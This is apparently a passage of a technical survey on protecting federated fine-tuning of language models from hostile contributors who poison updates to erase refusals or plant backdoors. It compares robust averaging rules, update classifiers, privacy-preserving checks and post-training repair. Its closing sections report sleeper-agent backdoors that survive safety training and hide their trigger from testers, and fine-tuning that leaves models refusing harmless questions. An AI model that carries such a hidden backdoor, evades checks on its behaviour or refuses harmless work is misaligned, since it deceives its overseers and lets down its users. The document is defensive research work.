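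A plain average has a breakdown point of zero. If nine contributors send the number 1 and the tenth sends 1,000,001, the average is 100,001, and the tenth could have moved it to any other value by sending a different number.

No rule can have a breakdown point above one half if it uses only the updates and not who sent them. Suppose five of ten contributors send 0 and the other five send 100. Either group could be the honest one. The rule gets the same ten numbers in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which must be at least 50 away from the honest value in one of them. The attackers can widen the gap as much as they like, so the error has no limit. To get around this, a coordinator needs outside information, such as a member it already trusts or test data of its own.

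### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A real update contains millions of numbers, but one number is enough to show how the rules work. Suppose five honest contributors send 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, which average 4.4, and two hostile ones each send 20. The plain average of all seven is 8.9.

The median is the middle value after sorting, here 5. For a real update, the coordinator takes the median of each number separately, so this rule is called the coordinate-wise median.

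To use the trimmed mean, the coordinator must guess the largest possible number of attackers. If the guess is two, the coordinator drops the two smallest and two largest values and averages the rest (4, 5 and 9), which gives 6. The teaching page *Byzantine robust aggregation* warns that a guess that is too low leaves hostile values in, and a guess that is too high discards honest updates, which does the most harm when honest contributors' data differ.

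Krum picks one contributor's whole update and discards the others. With n contributors, of whom at most f are hostile, it works like this:

1. For each update, measure the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances.
3. Choose the update with the lowest total.

In the example, each total is the sum of three squared distances. The update 3 has the lowest total, 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, while each hostile update has 0 + 121 + 225 = 346, so Krum returns 3. If the attackers had sent 1,000 instead of 20, the plain average would have risen to 289, but the other three results would have stayed the same.

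Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of contributors and f is the number of attackers. Under this condition, the total for any hostile update includes distances to at least two honest ones, so attackers can't get an update selected just by submitting similar ones. A group of ten can include up to three attackers, and a group needs at least five members to tolerate one.

Attackers can still determine the result by sending plausible values. If the two hostile contributors send 7, each gets a total of 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, and Krum picks their update. That update is within the range of honest values, which is what the guarantee is meant to ensure.

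### When honest contributors disagree

These rules work best when honest updates resemble one another. Suppose three honest contributors each learn something different and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average keeps a third of each update. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing even without an attacker.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much such differences lower the breakdown point. They describe each honest contributor i by its gradient g_i, the direction and strength with which its data push the model. If g is the average honest gradient, they assume that

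average of ‖g_i − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

G is the disagreement that can remain when the average push is zero, and B is how fast disagreement can grow as the average push gets stronger. They prove that no method can guarantee a small training error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The limit is the familiar one half when B = 0, one third when B = 1, and one sixth when B = 2.

To see what these values mean, suppose a fraction p of the honest contributors have data that teach a certain lesson, all equally strongly, and the rest have data that don't bear on it. Leaving G aside, B² is then (1 − p)/p, so B is 1 when half of the honest contributors teach the lesson and 2 when a fifth do. The formula gives a limit of p/(1 + p), which means the attackers must be fewer than the honest contributors who teach the lesson. The earlier argument about a hostile half still applies, but only among the contributors who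 push for or against the lesson. The proof by Allouah and colleagues is similar: f contributors want one result, f want another, and the rest have so little preference that either set of f could be the attackers.

If this also holds for safety training, a project that gets its refusal training from only a few members could be vulnerable to just a few attackers, however many other honest members it has.

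The table gives the largest number of hostile contributors that each condition allows.

| Contributors whose updates the rule combines | Median or trimmed mean, similar honest data | Krum, similar honest data | Upper limit for any rule, B = 1 | Upper limit for any rule, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 49 | 48 | 33 | 16 |

The figures in the last two columns are optimistic because Allouah and colleagues know of no existing rule that reaches the limit exactly. Error also grows well before the number of attackers reaches the limit. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With three attackers among ten contributors, the fraction is 0.75 when B = 0 and 3 when B = 1, so the smallest error a method can guarantee is four times as large for the same G.

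In one experiment, ten honest contributors trained a simple classifier for handwritten digits alongside one to nine hostile ones, who reversed the direction of their updates. Each contributor had examples of only one digit. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and a fourth rule all failed once the hostile share passed a quarter, which happened with the fourth attacker, even though a preparatory step averaged every update with its nearest neighbours. But in a small regression task, a trimmed mean with the same step coped with three attackers among ten, although each honest contributor held just one data point.

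So the practical limit depends on the task. B is hard to estimate even for the digit classifier, and none of the language model experiments described below measured it.

### Three attackers in fifteen, all taking part

The experiment by Li and colleagues with 12 honest and three hostile contributors is a fairly clean test because all 15 took part in every round. The hostile share was 20%, well below one half, and the attackers did not try to evade the rules.

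Besides the median, they tried three other rules. The geometric median (GeoMed) is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. DnC, short for "divide and conquer", finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes a preset number of updates that lie furthest along it. ClippedClustering shrinks any update larger than the typical size of earlier ones, then sorts the updates by direction into two clusters and averages the larger cluster.

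The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench for Phi-3.5-mini, in percent. It was 1.3% before the joint training.

| Honest contributors' data | Plain average | Median | GeoMed | DnC | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medical | 83.5 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All maths | 49.5 | 40.5 | 46.5 | 85.5 | 3.0 |
| Six medical, six maths | 77.5 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |

With medical data, DnC and ClippedClustering stopped the attack almost completely. Medical accuracy was about 64% with either rule, the same as with the plain average. Maths accuracy stayed at about 79% with both rules but fell from 80% to 71% with the plain average, so the attackers had apparently damaged the model's maths ability as well as its safety.

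The median did not help, although three attackers in 15 is less than half the number it should tolerate, possibly because it limits each attacker's influence without removing it. If all three hostile values for a weight are higher than every honest one, the median of the 15 is the eighth-lowest of the 12 honest values instead of the midpoint between the sixth and seventh. If the honest values are normally distributed, this shifts the median by about 0.3 standard deviations. The shift is small for one weight, but the attackers can cause it in millions of weights and in the same direction every round.

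Li and colleagues attribute the failures of DnC and ClippedClustering to differences among honest contributors. This fits the mixed run, where updates may have differed most between medicine and maths. If so, DnC would have removed honest contributors. Its medical accuracy supports this guess, since it ended at 52%, below the 57% the model started with, while the plain average reached nearly 60%. ClippedClustering had to sort three natural groups into two clusters. If it put the three attackers with either set of six honest contributors, they would have been part of a majority of nine and had a third of the weight instead of a fifth.

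But differences among honest contributors don't explain why DnC failed when all the honest data were maths problems. The attack success rate there was 36 points higher with DnC than with the plain average. Even if DnC had removed three honest contributors every time, the attackers' weight would only have risen from 20% to 25%. A coordinator who had tested DnC on the medical task and then used it for maths would have made the model less safe.

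### What the guarantees promise

The median's failure on the medical data doesn't contradict any theorem, because the theorems don't cover refusals. Allouah and colleagues use two kinds of guarantee. The first applies to a single round and limits the squared distance between the combined update and the honest average to at most a constant κ times the average squared spread of the honest updates. The second applies to the finished model and requires its average training error on the honest contributors' data to be close to the lowest possible.

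A coordinator can't use either to determine how many harmful requests the model will refuse. Suppose 3% of the honest examples are refusals and the model's error on those examples rises by 2 units, while its error on everything else stays the same. The average error rises by only 0.06, which is easy to overlook, yet the model may have stopped refusing. In the experiment by Li's group, the honest contributors' data contained no intentional refusals, so a model could fit their medical questions perfectly and still help anyone who asked how to build a bomb.

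The guarantee for a single round is more relevant, because honest training alone left the model's refusals almost intact. A combined update close enough to the honest average should also leave them almost intact. But "close" is relative to how much honest updates differ, and a small change in the wrong direction may weaken refusals.

The theory also simplifies the training. In the method that Allouah and colleagues analyse, each contributor sends the exact gradient for all its data at every step, whereas contributors to a language model typically take ten or more steps on small batches before sending anything. For models this complicated, the theorem guarantees only that training will approach a point where the average of the honest contributors' gradients is small, and the model at that point may not be good.

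### When the coordinator draws three of ten

A limit on the hostile share has to hold in every round, among the contributors whose updates the coordinator combines. The limit is much harder to meet when each round uses a random sample of contributors. The table shows how often a random draw of three contributors out of ten includes attackers.

| Hostile contributors in the group | No attacker drawn | One attacker in three | Hostile majority |
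|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 52.5% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

No rule that treats contributors alike can help in rounds where most contributors are hostile. Tao and colleagues call such rounds "rare cases", but when 30% of all contributors are hostile, as in their main experiments, these rounds should make up more than a sixth of the total.

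Rounds with one attacker are also a problem. The median can tolerate one attacker in three if the honest updates are similar. If they differ as much as B = 1 allows, the hostile share must be below a third, so the 71% of rounds that include any attacker have no guarantee. Krum's condition allows no attackers among three contributors. If the coordinator sets the expected number of attackers to one, Krum adds up 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 distances for each update, so every total is zero and the totals can't be used to choose between updates.

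Larger samples reduce the chance of a hostile majority, but slowly. In a very large group with 30% hostile contributors, attackers would have a majority in 22% of rounds with samples of three contributors, 8% with samples of 11 and 3% with samples of 21. If 20% of contributors were hostile, the figures would be 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

In the experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, the standard rules probably had only three updates to combine in each round. Both groups report that the coordinator draws three contributors per round, and the formula for Tao and colleagues' own defence combines only the updates from those drawn. But neither group states explicitly how it set up the standard rules, and Ye and colleagues seem to include all ten contributors in one comparison of updates.

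With three updates, the way the software rounds also matters. Trimming one value from each end leaves just the median, but a program set to trim 30% from each end and round down would trim nothing and return the plain average. This is only a guess, but such rounding may explain why the trimmed mean's MD-Judge scores stay within two points of the plain average's in the results from Ye and colleagues.

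### Standard rules at a 30% share

Ye and colleagues tested six robust averaging rules against three hostile contributors in ten. The rules were the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, DnC and two that give less weight to suspicious contributors. Across four combinations of honest and hostile data, the attacks lowered the safety rate measured by MD-Judge by 31 to 55 points, and no rule raised it by more than 5.4 points over plain averaging. Some of these gains may be due to chance, since the same rules moved the score by up to three points in either direction when there were no attackers.

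Keyword matching shows larger gains in some cases, up to 15 points. The only test that varied the hostile share also used keyword matching to score safety. These are safety rates in percent for Llama 2, with WildChat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the hostile data. A run without attackers scored 79%.

| Hostile share | Plain average | Krum | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
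| 20% | 36.2 | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| 40% | 34.0 | 36.9 | 34.2 |

Krum and DnC helped considerably when 20% of contributors were attackers, but hardly at all above that. At 10%, they did worse than plain averaging, even though a single attacker can never be a majority of the three contributors the coordinator draws. Neither rule should protect a model better against two attackers than against one, so the chance selection of contributors probably affected these figures. Even so, no result here is close to the score without attackers.

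Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to the similarity between honest and hostile updates. Both kinds of contributor train the model to give detailed, direct answers, the honest ones to ordinary questions and the hostile ones to harmful questions. In a group with four attackers and several kinds of honest data, the hostile updates didn't form a separate cluster, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest contributors.

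This explanation is plausible, but sampling could also have caused much of the failure, and the experiments don't separate the two. Li's results suggest that hostile updates can be quite easy to tell apart from honest ones when every contributor takes part and the honest data are narrow enough. Repeating the Ye group's experiment with all ten contributors in every round would show how much of the failure is due to sampling.

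Tao and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and seven rules. The table shows the safety rate, as measured by MD-Judge, for plain averaging and the three rules that did best overall. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, and FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds random noise. The last column shows plain averaging with one fewer attacker.

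| Model and data (honest + hostile) | Plain average, 3 hostile | Multi-Krum, 3 hostile | DnC, 3 hostile | FLAME, 3 hostile | Plain average, 2 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | 14.8 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| Llama, WildChat + BeaverTails | 7.9 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama, LMSYS-Chat + MaliciousGen | 12.3 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| Llama, WildChat + MaliciousGen | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
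| Qwen, LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | 44.2 | 59.0 | 67.1 | 61.2 | 66.9 |
| Qwen, WildChat + BeaverTails | 37.7 | 61.0 | 64.6 | 62.3 | 51.9 |
| Qwen, LMSYS-Chat + MaliciousGen | 31.4 | 60.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen, WildChat + MaliciousGen | 26.4 | 56.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 32.3 |

On Llama, having one fewer attacker worked better than any of the seven rules, and with WildChat and BeaverTails all seven did slightly worse than plain averaging. On Qwen, the rules in the table improved safety substantially. When the hostile data came from MaliciousGen, FLAME more than doubled the safety rate with either kind of honest data. The best results were still 27 to 34 points below the roughly 96% that Qwen scored without attackers, and DnC and FLAME also reduced its general helpfulness somewhat.

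The models probably differ because Qwen already tended to refuse, so a rule only had to reduce the attackers' weight to preserve much of that behavior. Llama seems to have depended on the few refusals in the honest data, and rules that discard unusual updates may have weakened the effect of those refusals along with the attack.

Qwen's results also show that a rule can help even where its guarantee doesn't apply, since no version of Krum has a guarantee for three updates when one comes from an attacker. But a coordinator can't count on this. Ye and colleagues tried Krum and DnC in groups of 50 and 100 with 30% of contributors still hostile, and the safety rate measured by MD-Judge stayed between 11% and 15%, compared with about 55% without attackers.

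## Telling hostile updates from honest ones

Krum, DnC and similar rules have no example of a hostile update to compare against, so they screen for updates that differ from the rest. A coordinator could do better if hostile updates had a distinctive feature, but published experiments seem to conflict on whether they do.

Ye and colleagues found no such feature in their experiment with four attackers, which fits their argument that honest and hostile contributors teach similar lessons. Their heat map compared every pair of updates at round 100 by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. But Tao and colleagues, using the same two harmful datasets and two of the three honest ones, caught almost every hostile contributor with a simple classifier applied to the updates.

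### Why both findings can hold

Cosine similarity reflects every difference between two updates, and harmfulness may be a small part of the total. Suppose every update has length 1, and its squared length has three parts. Half comes from something all contributors teach, such as answering directly. Another 49% comes from each contributor's own subjects, languages and style. The last 1% comes from a component that points one way for hostile contributors and the opposite way for honest ones.

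If the individual parts are unrelated, two hostile updates have a similarity of 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51, while a hostile and an honest one have 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. A shared language could easily change the similarity between two contributors' updates by more than this 0.02 gap, so grouping updates by similarity might sort them by language instead of identifying the attackers. But someone with labelled examples of both kinds can train a classifier to use only the direction that separates them, along which hostile updates score +0.1 and honest ones −0.1.

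Tao and colleagues also published a plot in which the two kinds of update look clearly separate. They made it with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the view that best separates the groups, so the plot doesn't contradict the heat map from Ye and colleagues.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement too. The classifier learned from updates in the first ten rounds and became less precise in later ones, whereas Ye and colleagues looked at the last round.

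### How the classifier works

The defence, called Safe-FedLLM, runs a classifier on a small part of each LoRA adapter. An adapter changes one of the model's weight matrices by adding the product of two much smaller matrices, BA. Matrix A condenses the layer's input to eight numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. The classifier uses only the B matrices in the model's first layer. For Llama 3.1, these contain about 41,000 of the adapter's 3.4 million weights, judging by the adapter's total size.

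1. Subtract the B matrices at the start of local training from the later ones, and put all the differences into one list, x.
2. Scale x to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. Compute the score s = σ(a·x + c), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.8 counts as hostile.
4. Use the scores to give the contributor a security factor w between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply the contributor's usual weight in the average by w, then rescale everyone's weights to add up to 1.

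The numbers a and c come from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier to labelled examples. Tao and colleagues produced the examples beforehand by simulating a federation in which half the contributors were hostile.

They tried three ways of setting w. The step version scores the adapter after each of the ten local training steps, and w is roughly the share of recent steps that looked honest. The final-update version uses only the score at the end of local training, averaged over the rounds a contributor has joined. In the shadow version, each contributor also trains a second adapter, which is used only for classification and never enters the shared model. If the classifier flags a fraction ρ of that adapter's training steps, then w = (1 − ρ)⁷. One flagged step in ten cuts w to 0.48, and three cut it to 0.08.

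The final-update version is more lenient. Its formula gives a factor of 0.99 for a score of 0, and still gives a factor of 0.13 for a score of 1. If a round has two honest contributors with scores of 0 and one hostile contributor with a score of 1, the hostile one gets 6% of the weight instead of 33%. With two hostile contributors and one honest one, the hostile pair gets 21% instead of 67%.

If all three are hostile, rescaling would restore their full weight, so the coordinator skips any round in which the average factor is below 0.2. This is an advantage over the standard robust rules, which cannot detect a round with a hostile majority.

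### Results from 20% to 50% hostile

The table shows Llama 3.1's safety rates in percent, as judged by MD-Judge. Without attackers or a defence, the rate was 75.8% with the first pair of datasets and 52.7% with the second.

| Data (honest + hostile) | Defence | 20% hostile | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | None | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | Step | 70.2 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
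| LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | Final update | 76.9 | 66.0 | 56.9 | 74.4 |
| LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | Shadow | 77.3 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 75.4 |
| WildChat + MaliciousGen | None | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| WildChat + MaliciousGen | Step | 44.0 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 42.5 |
| WildChat + MaliciousGen | Final update | 50.0 | 55.8 | 51.4 | 38.7 |
| WildChat + MaliciousGen | Shadow | 47.9 | 51.4 | 47.9 | 36.7 |

With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the shadow version kept the safety rate between 75% and 77% at every hostile share, about the same as in a run without attackers. No robust averaging rule came close to this on Llama. Because the labelled examples give the coordinator outside information, the defence also works at a 50% hostile share, where no rule that only compares updates can have a guarantee.

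The results with WildChat are weaker, but missed attackers aren't the reason. When half the contributors were hostile and used MaliciousGen, the shadow version caught all of them and flagged no honest contributor, yet the safety rate was still 16 points below the run without attackers. Five honest contributors had made way for the attackers, and their refusals were missing from the training. Without a defence, the rate fell by 48 points, so about a third of that damage may come from losing honest data. (This is a rough estimate, since the less accurate step version did six points better on the same data.)

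Across all Llama runs, the shadow version caught more than 99% of hostile updates and flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. The final-update version caught all the hostile ones but also flagged 2.5% to 17% of the honest ones. The safety rate with this version still dropped to 57% in one run, probably because a contributor keeps 13% to 37% of its usual factor after the classifier flags it.

On Qwen with 30% hostile contributors, the shadow version scored 96% to 97% with every pair of datasets, again matching the runs without attackers. The final-update version ranged from 57% to 96%. Its lowest score came with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, where Multi-Krum and another standard rule, FoolsGold, did slightly better without labelled examples.

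### What the classifier has to know in advance

Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on the same kind of attack they tested it against. They kept its training examples separate from the ones in the test runs, but both came from the same four datasets. They report no test with an unfamiliar source of harmful answers. They also didn't test backdoors or contributors who mix a few harmful answers into mostly honest data. Updates from such contributors should look much more like honest ones.

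The classifier also requires adapters that start from the same random seed as those it was trained on. In LoRA, the gradient for B is proportional to GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, so the same G changes B differently when a different seed produces a different A. A coordinator that sends everyone the same starting adapter can probably meet this condition, although Tao and colleagues warn that it may be hard to guarantee in practice. A new base model usually requires a new classifier as well.

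During training, the updates drift away from the early ones the classifier learned from. The step and final-update versions therefore fix every contributor's factor after round 20 and keep it for the remaining 80 rounds, whatever the contributor does. The shadow version avoids the drift by starting from a fixed adapter, but requires training twice as many weights.

None of the attackers adapted to the defence, so the safety rates of 75% to 77% apply only to attackers who don't know about the classifier or don't try to get past it. The shadow version looks especially exposed because contributors train their own shadow adapters, and the method doesn't check that they use the same data for these as for their real updates. The step version has a similar problem, because the coordinator has to trust the intermediate steps that contributors report. Only the final-update version reads the update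 that the coordinator averages.

Even that version examines B without A. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that each matrix can look harmless separately while their product is harmful, and that standard anomaly detectors miss this. They didn't attack Safe-FedLLM, so it is unclear how well its classifier would detect such an attack.

A defence can be tested against attackers who know how it works. *FedLSG* (2026) did this with a defence for networks that classify items in a graph, giving the attackers full knowledge of the defence and letting them optimise their attack against the whole system. Their success rate rose only slightly. This doesn't show how well Safe-FedLLM would do, but a similar test of it would be more informative than testing it on another pair of datasets.

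### Checks without labelled attacks

Two other defences try to find hostile updates without labelled examples. *FedGraph* assumes that attackers with a shared goal send unusually similar updates, while honest contributors' updates vary more. It links any two contributors whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, describes each contributor by its position in the resulting network, and looks for a majority group with similar positions. It gives no weight to contributors outside that group.

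In experiments with ten contributors, up to four of them hostile, *FedGraph*'s method caught 95.5% of the attackers and flagged 2.3% of the honest contributors. FLAME caught 16% of the attackers and flagged half of the honest contributors. Under attacks meant to make the model answer harmful requests, Llama without a defence answered them 40% to 47% of the time even when the trigger was absent. With *FedGraph*'s method, that rate was at most 1%.

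This seems to contradict the heat map from Ye and colleagues, but their four attackers used two different datasets and shared no trigger, while attackers who plant the same backdoor have more in common. *FedGraph* also did worse when honest contributors' data differed greatly, catching only 56% of the attackers in one such test. A lone attacker has no accomplices whose updates could match its own.

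*FedLNS*, from August 2026, examines the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a model. The coordinator stores each contributor's latest changes to these layers and uses the median of all stored changes as a reference. It then checks whether the current round's contributors form one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the group closer to the reference.

The stored history reduces the risk from unlucky draws. In the experiments, the coordinator drew 20 of 200 contributors each round. If 40% of the 200 are hostile, attackers have a majority in roughly one round in nine. But screening starts only after the coordinator has seen 100 different contributors, and the chance that at least half of those are hostile is well under 1%.

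With 40% of contributors hostile, *FedLNS* cut the rise in perplexity from 28% under plain averaging to 2.8%. However, perplexity measures language quality, and the only other measure was how spread out the model's predictions were. Neither tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. The attackers replaced every word the model was supposed to predict with a random one, which is much cruder than teaching it fluent harmful answers. The models were also small and trained from scratch. One ended with a perplexity of about 1,280, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 1,280 equally likely words.

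It is also unclear how *FedLNS* would work with LoRA, since adapter training normally leaves the normalisation layers fixed. The coordinator would have no changes in those layers to compare.

Both methods depend on hostile updates having a detectable pattern. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (2025) argues that attackers can use generative models to imitate the patterns in honest updates. *FedLNS* explicitly does not consider attackers who imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers.

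### When privacy hides the updates

The coordinator normally has to see individual updates to screen them. Secure aggregation hides them from the coordinator, because an update can reveal information about the private data behind it. In one common design, each pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three contributors have the values 1, 3 and 20. They might then send 10, 1 and 13. The total is still 24, so the coordinator can compute the average, but it can't tell that one value was far from the others.

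The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes some partial solutions. Contributors can prove cryptographically that their updates are below a size limit without revealing them. The coordinator can also approximate the geometric median from a few secure sums. But secure aggregation was designed for sums, and it was unclear which other robust rules could work with it efficiently.

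Some systems reveal only how similar the updates are. In *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020), contributors calculate the distances between one another's updates from secret shares, which are fragments that reveal nothing on their own, and the coordinator uses the distances to remove outliers. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a newer system, PEAR, that computes similarities under encryption. These methods protect privacy, but they give the coordinator the same kind of information that failed to reveal the attackers in Ye and colleagues' experiment. The Safe-FedLLM score might be a better fit because, apart from the scaling in step 2, the calculation is mostly a weighted sum, which suits these cryptographic methods. Tao and colleagues didn't try this.

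*FedGT* (2023) tries to identify hostile contributors by group testing. For example, nine contributors could be arranged in a three-by-three grid. The coordinator gets one secure sum for each row and column and tests the six resulting models. If one contributor is hostile and its influence is strong enough to show, the models for its row and column fail, which identifies it. The coordinator can't work out the nine individual updates from six sums. But two attackers in different rows and columns would leave four suspects, and a sum of three updates hides each one less well than a sum of nine.

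Another option is to filter the data before training. *FedDetox* does this on the contributors' own devices, so the coordinator doesn't need to see the data or the individual updates. But a hostile contributor could skip the filter.

### Checking contributors one at a time

Even a coordinator that can see everything may miss a problem if it checks each contributor separately. In the experiments by Clarke's group, for example, some poisoned data produced a backdoor only when clean data from the same task was added.

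Screening by score can fail in a similar way when many unwitting contributors each have a little poisoned data. Suppose every update scores 0.7, below the threshold of 0.8. The final-update version of Safe-FedLLM then gives each one a factor of 0.52. Rescaling returns all the weights to their original values, so the result is a plain average. The average factor is far above 0.2, so the coordinator doesn't skip the round.

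LoRA can add another effect if the coordinator averages the A and B matrices separately. With two equal contributors, the combined change is

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms combine one contributor's B with the other's A. Neither contributor trained that combination, so checking each adapter separately wouldn't test it. The coordinator could avoid this by averaging the products BA, or it could test the combined adapter before sending it for the next round.

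## Restoring safety after training

A coordinator could let the joint training finish and then train the model on refusals before releasing it, and so may not need to find the hostile updates. If this works well, the number of hostile contributors hardly matters, since the coordinator would do the same final training whether one in ten contributors or four in ten were hostile.

The argument has four premises:

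- The damage is visible, so the coordinator can tell whether the repair has worked.
- Further training removes the damage.
- The model stays useful.
- The coordinator is honest, and has the data, the computing power and the control over the release that a repair requires.

### Repairing open loss of safety

Ye and colleagues repaired the models from their main experiments, in which three of the ten contributors were hostile. After the last round, the coordinator trained the shared LoRA adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which paired harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary instructions with helpful ones. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the safety rate measured by MD-Judge rose from 26.0% to 84.2%, above the 66.2% of a model trained without attackers.

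Ye's group compared three ways for the coordinator to get repair data: taking examples from an existing dataset, having another language model write them, or having the attacked model write them. When a model wrote the data, it received a reminder that the harmful requests were dangerous, so that it would answer them safely. The table gives the safety rates in percent, as measured by MD-Judge.

| Honest + hostile data | No attack | Attacked | Repaired with an existing dataset | Repaired with another model's data | Repaired with its own data |
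|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 84.2 | 72.9 |
| WildChat + BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 17.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 |
| LMSYS-Chat + MaliciousGen | 66.2 | 11.4 | 34.3 | 83.1 | 72.7 |
| WildChat + MaliciousGen | 43.3 | 5.8 | 13.3 | 72.5 | 62.1 |

Repairing the models with another model's data worked best every time. Comparing the repaired models with the unattacked model is a little unfair, because the unattacked model hadn't received any extra training. When Ye's group gave an unattacked WildChat model the same repair, its safety rate rose from 43% to 75%. The two attacked WildChat models reached 82% and 73% after the repair, so the attack no longer had a visible effect on their scores.

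The existing dataset helped much less, and it left the unattacked WildChat model at 41%, about where it started. Ye and colleagues don't explain why. The model evidently learned little about refusing from this data, so a coordinator can't assume that every safety dataset will work.

More surprisingly, the attacked model could generate its own repair data. When given a reminder, it still produced enough safe answers that training on them raised its safety rate to between 58% and 73%. Even 100 steps of this training improved safety in all four combinations. Presumably the attack had changed the model's default responses without erasing what it had learned about harmful requests.

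The repair also worked in larger groups. Another model's data raised the safety rate from 11% to 81% with 15 attackers among 50 contributors, and from 9% to 82% with 30 among 100. Robust averaging during the joint training added little. After the repair, models trained with the six robust rules had safety rates of 82% to 88%, compared with 84% for plain averaging.

All of these models started as a pretrained Llama 2, so the repair taught them to refuse harmful requests, which they had never fully learned to do. Li and colleagues tested chat models that had learned to refuse such requests and then lost the habit. The attackers left early in their short experiment, and at the end three new contributors with safety data did all the training for a few rounds. The attack success rate fell below 10% on both lists of harmful requests, close to its level before the attack.

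The honest contributors' own training had hardly changed that rate, even though, judging by the published settings, they trained on roughly 10,000 medical examples after the attackers left. Restoring safety apparently required examples of refusing, and honest training on another subject was not a substitute, at least in that amount.

### What the repair costs

Li's repair made the models less useful. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell by up to 3% on medical questions and by 20% on maths problems. The group trained only on medicine, so some decline in maths was likely anyway, but it became much steeper during the repair. Li and colleagues conclude that realignment may not be the right defence when performance on the task is critical.

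Ye's repair did less harm. In the experiment where half of each honest contributor's data was programming exercises, the repaired model solved 17.7% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 14.6% before the repair and 17.1% for a model that was never attacked. These differences amount to only a few problems. General helpfulness, scored out of ten on MT-Bench, hardly changed with LMSYS-Chat. With WildChat, it fell from 4.75 without attackers to 4.33 or 4.13 after the attack and repair, depending on the hostile data. The repair probably caused most of this drop, since an unattacked model fell to 4.24 after the same training.

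The two groups' repair data may explain the difference. Ye's data included ordinary instructions with helpful answers, while Li's came entirely from a collection of conversations about harmlessness. If both groups kept the settings from their joint training, Li's learning rate was also 20 times higher.

Neither group measured how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, although safety training can make a model refuse too much. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, the model refused 29% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 6%. They weren't repairing a poisoned model, but their result shows that fine-tuning can have this side effect.

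Other work supports this. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) finds that realignment partly restores safety but often makes the model slightly less useful, and that it can make a model with robust safeguards less safe. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a new repair method that aims to restore safety without destroying what a model gained from its custom training, so researchers evidently don't consider the problem solved.

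### Backdoors after clean training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models with a backdoor that made them write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove such backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke the unsafe behaviour and then train against it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

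Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the work with two Llama models. Whether the backdoor survived depended on details such as the optimiser used to insert it. The researchers predict that training the original models to talk like pirates would have removed their backdoors. But this training replaces the model's usual way of answering, so it might only hide the backdoor. Checking this would require training the model to speak normally again and then retesting it.

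In the experiments by Souly's group, clean training always weakened backdoors. Clean pretraining weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly, and each further drop took much more training than the last. Fine-tuning was more effective. After Llama 3.1 had learned to answer harmful requests containing a trigger, fine-tuning it on 100,000 ordinary examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero, even though none of the examples contained a refusal.

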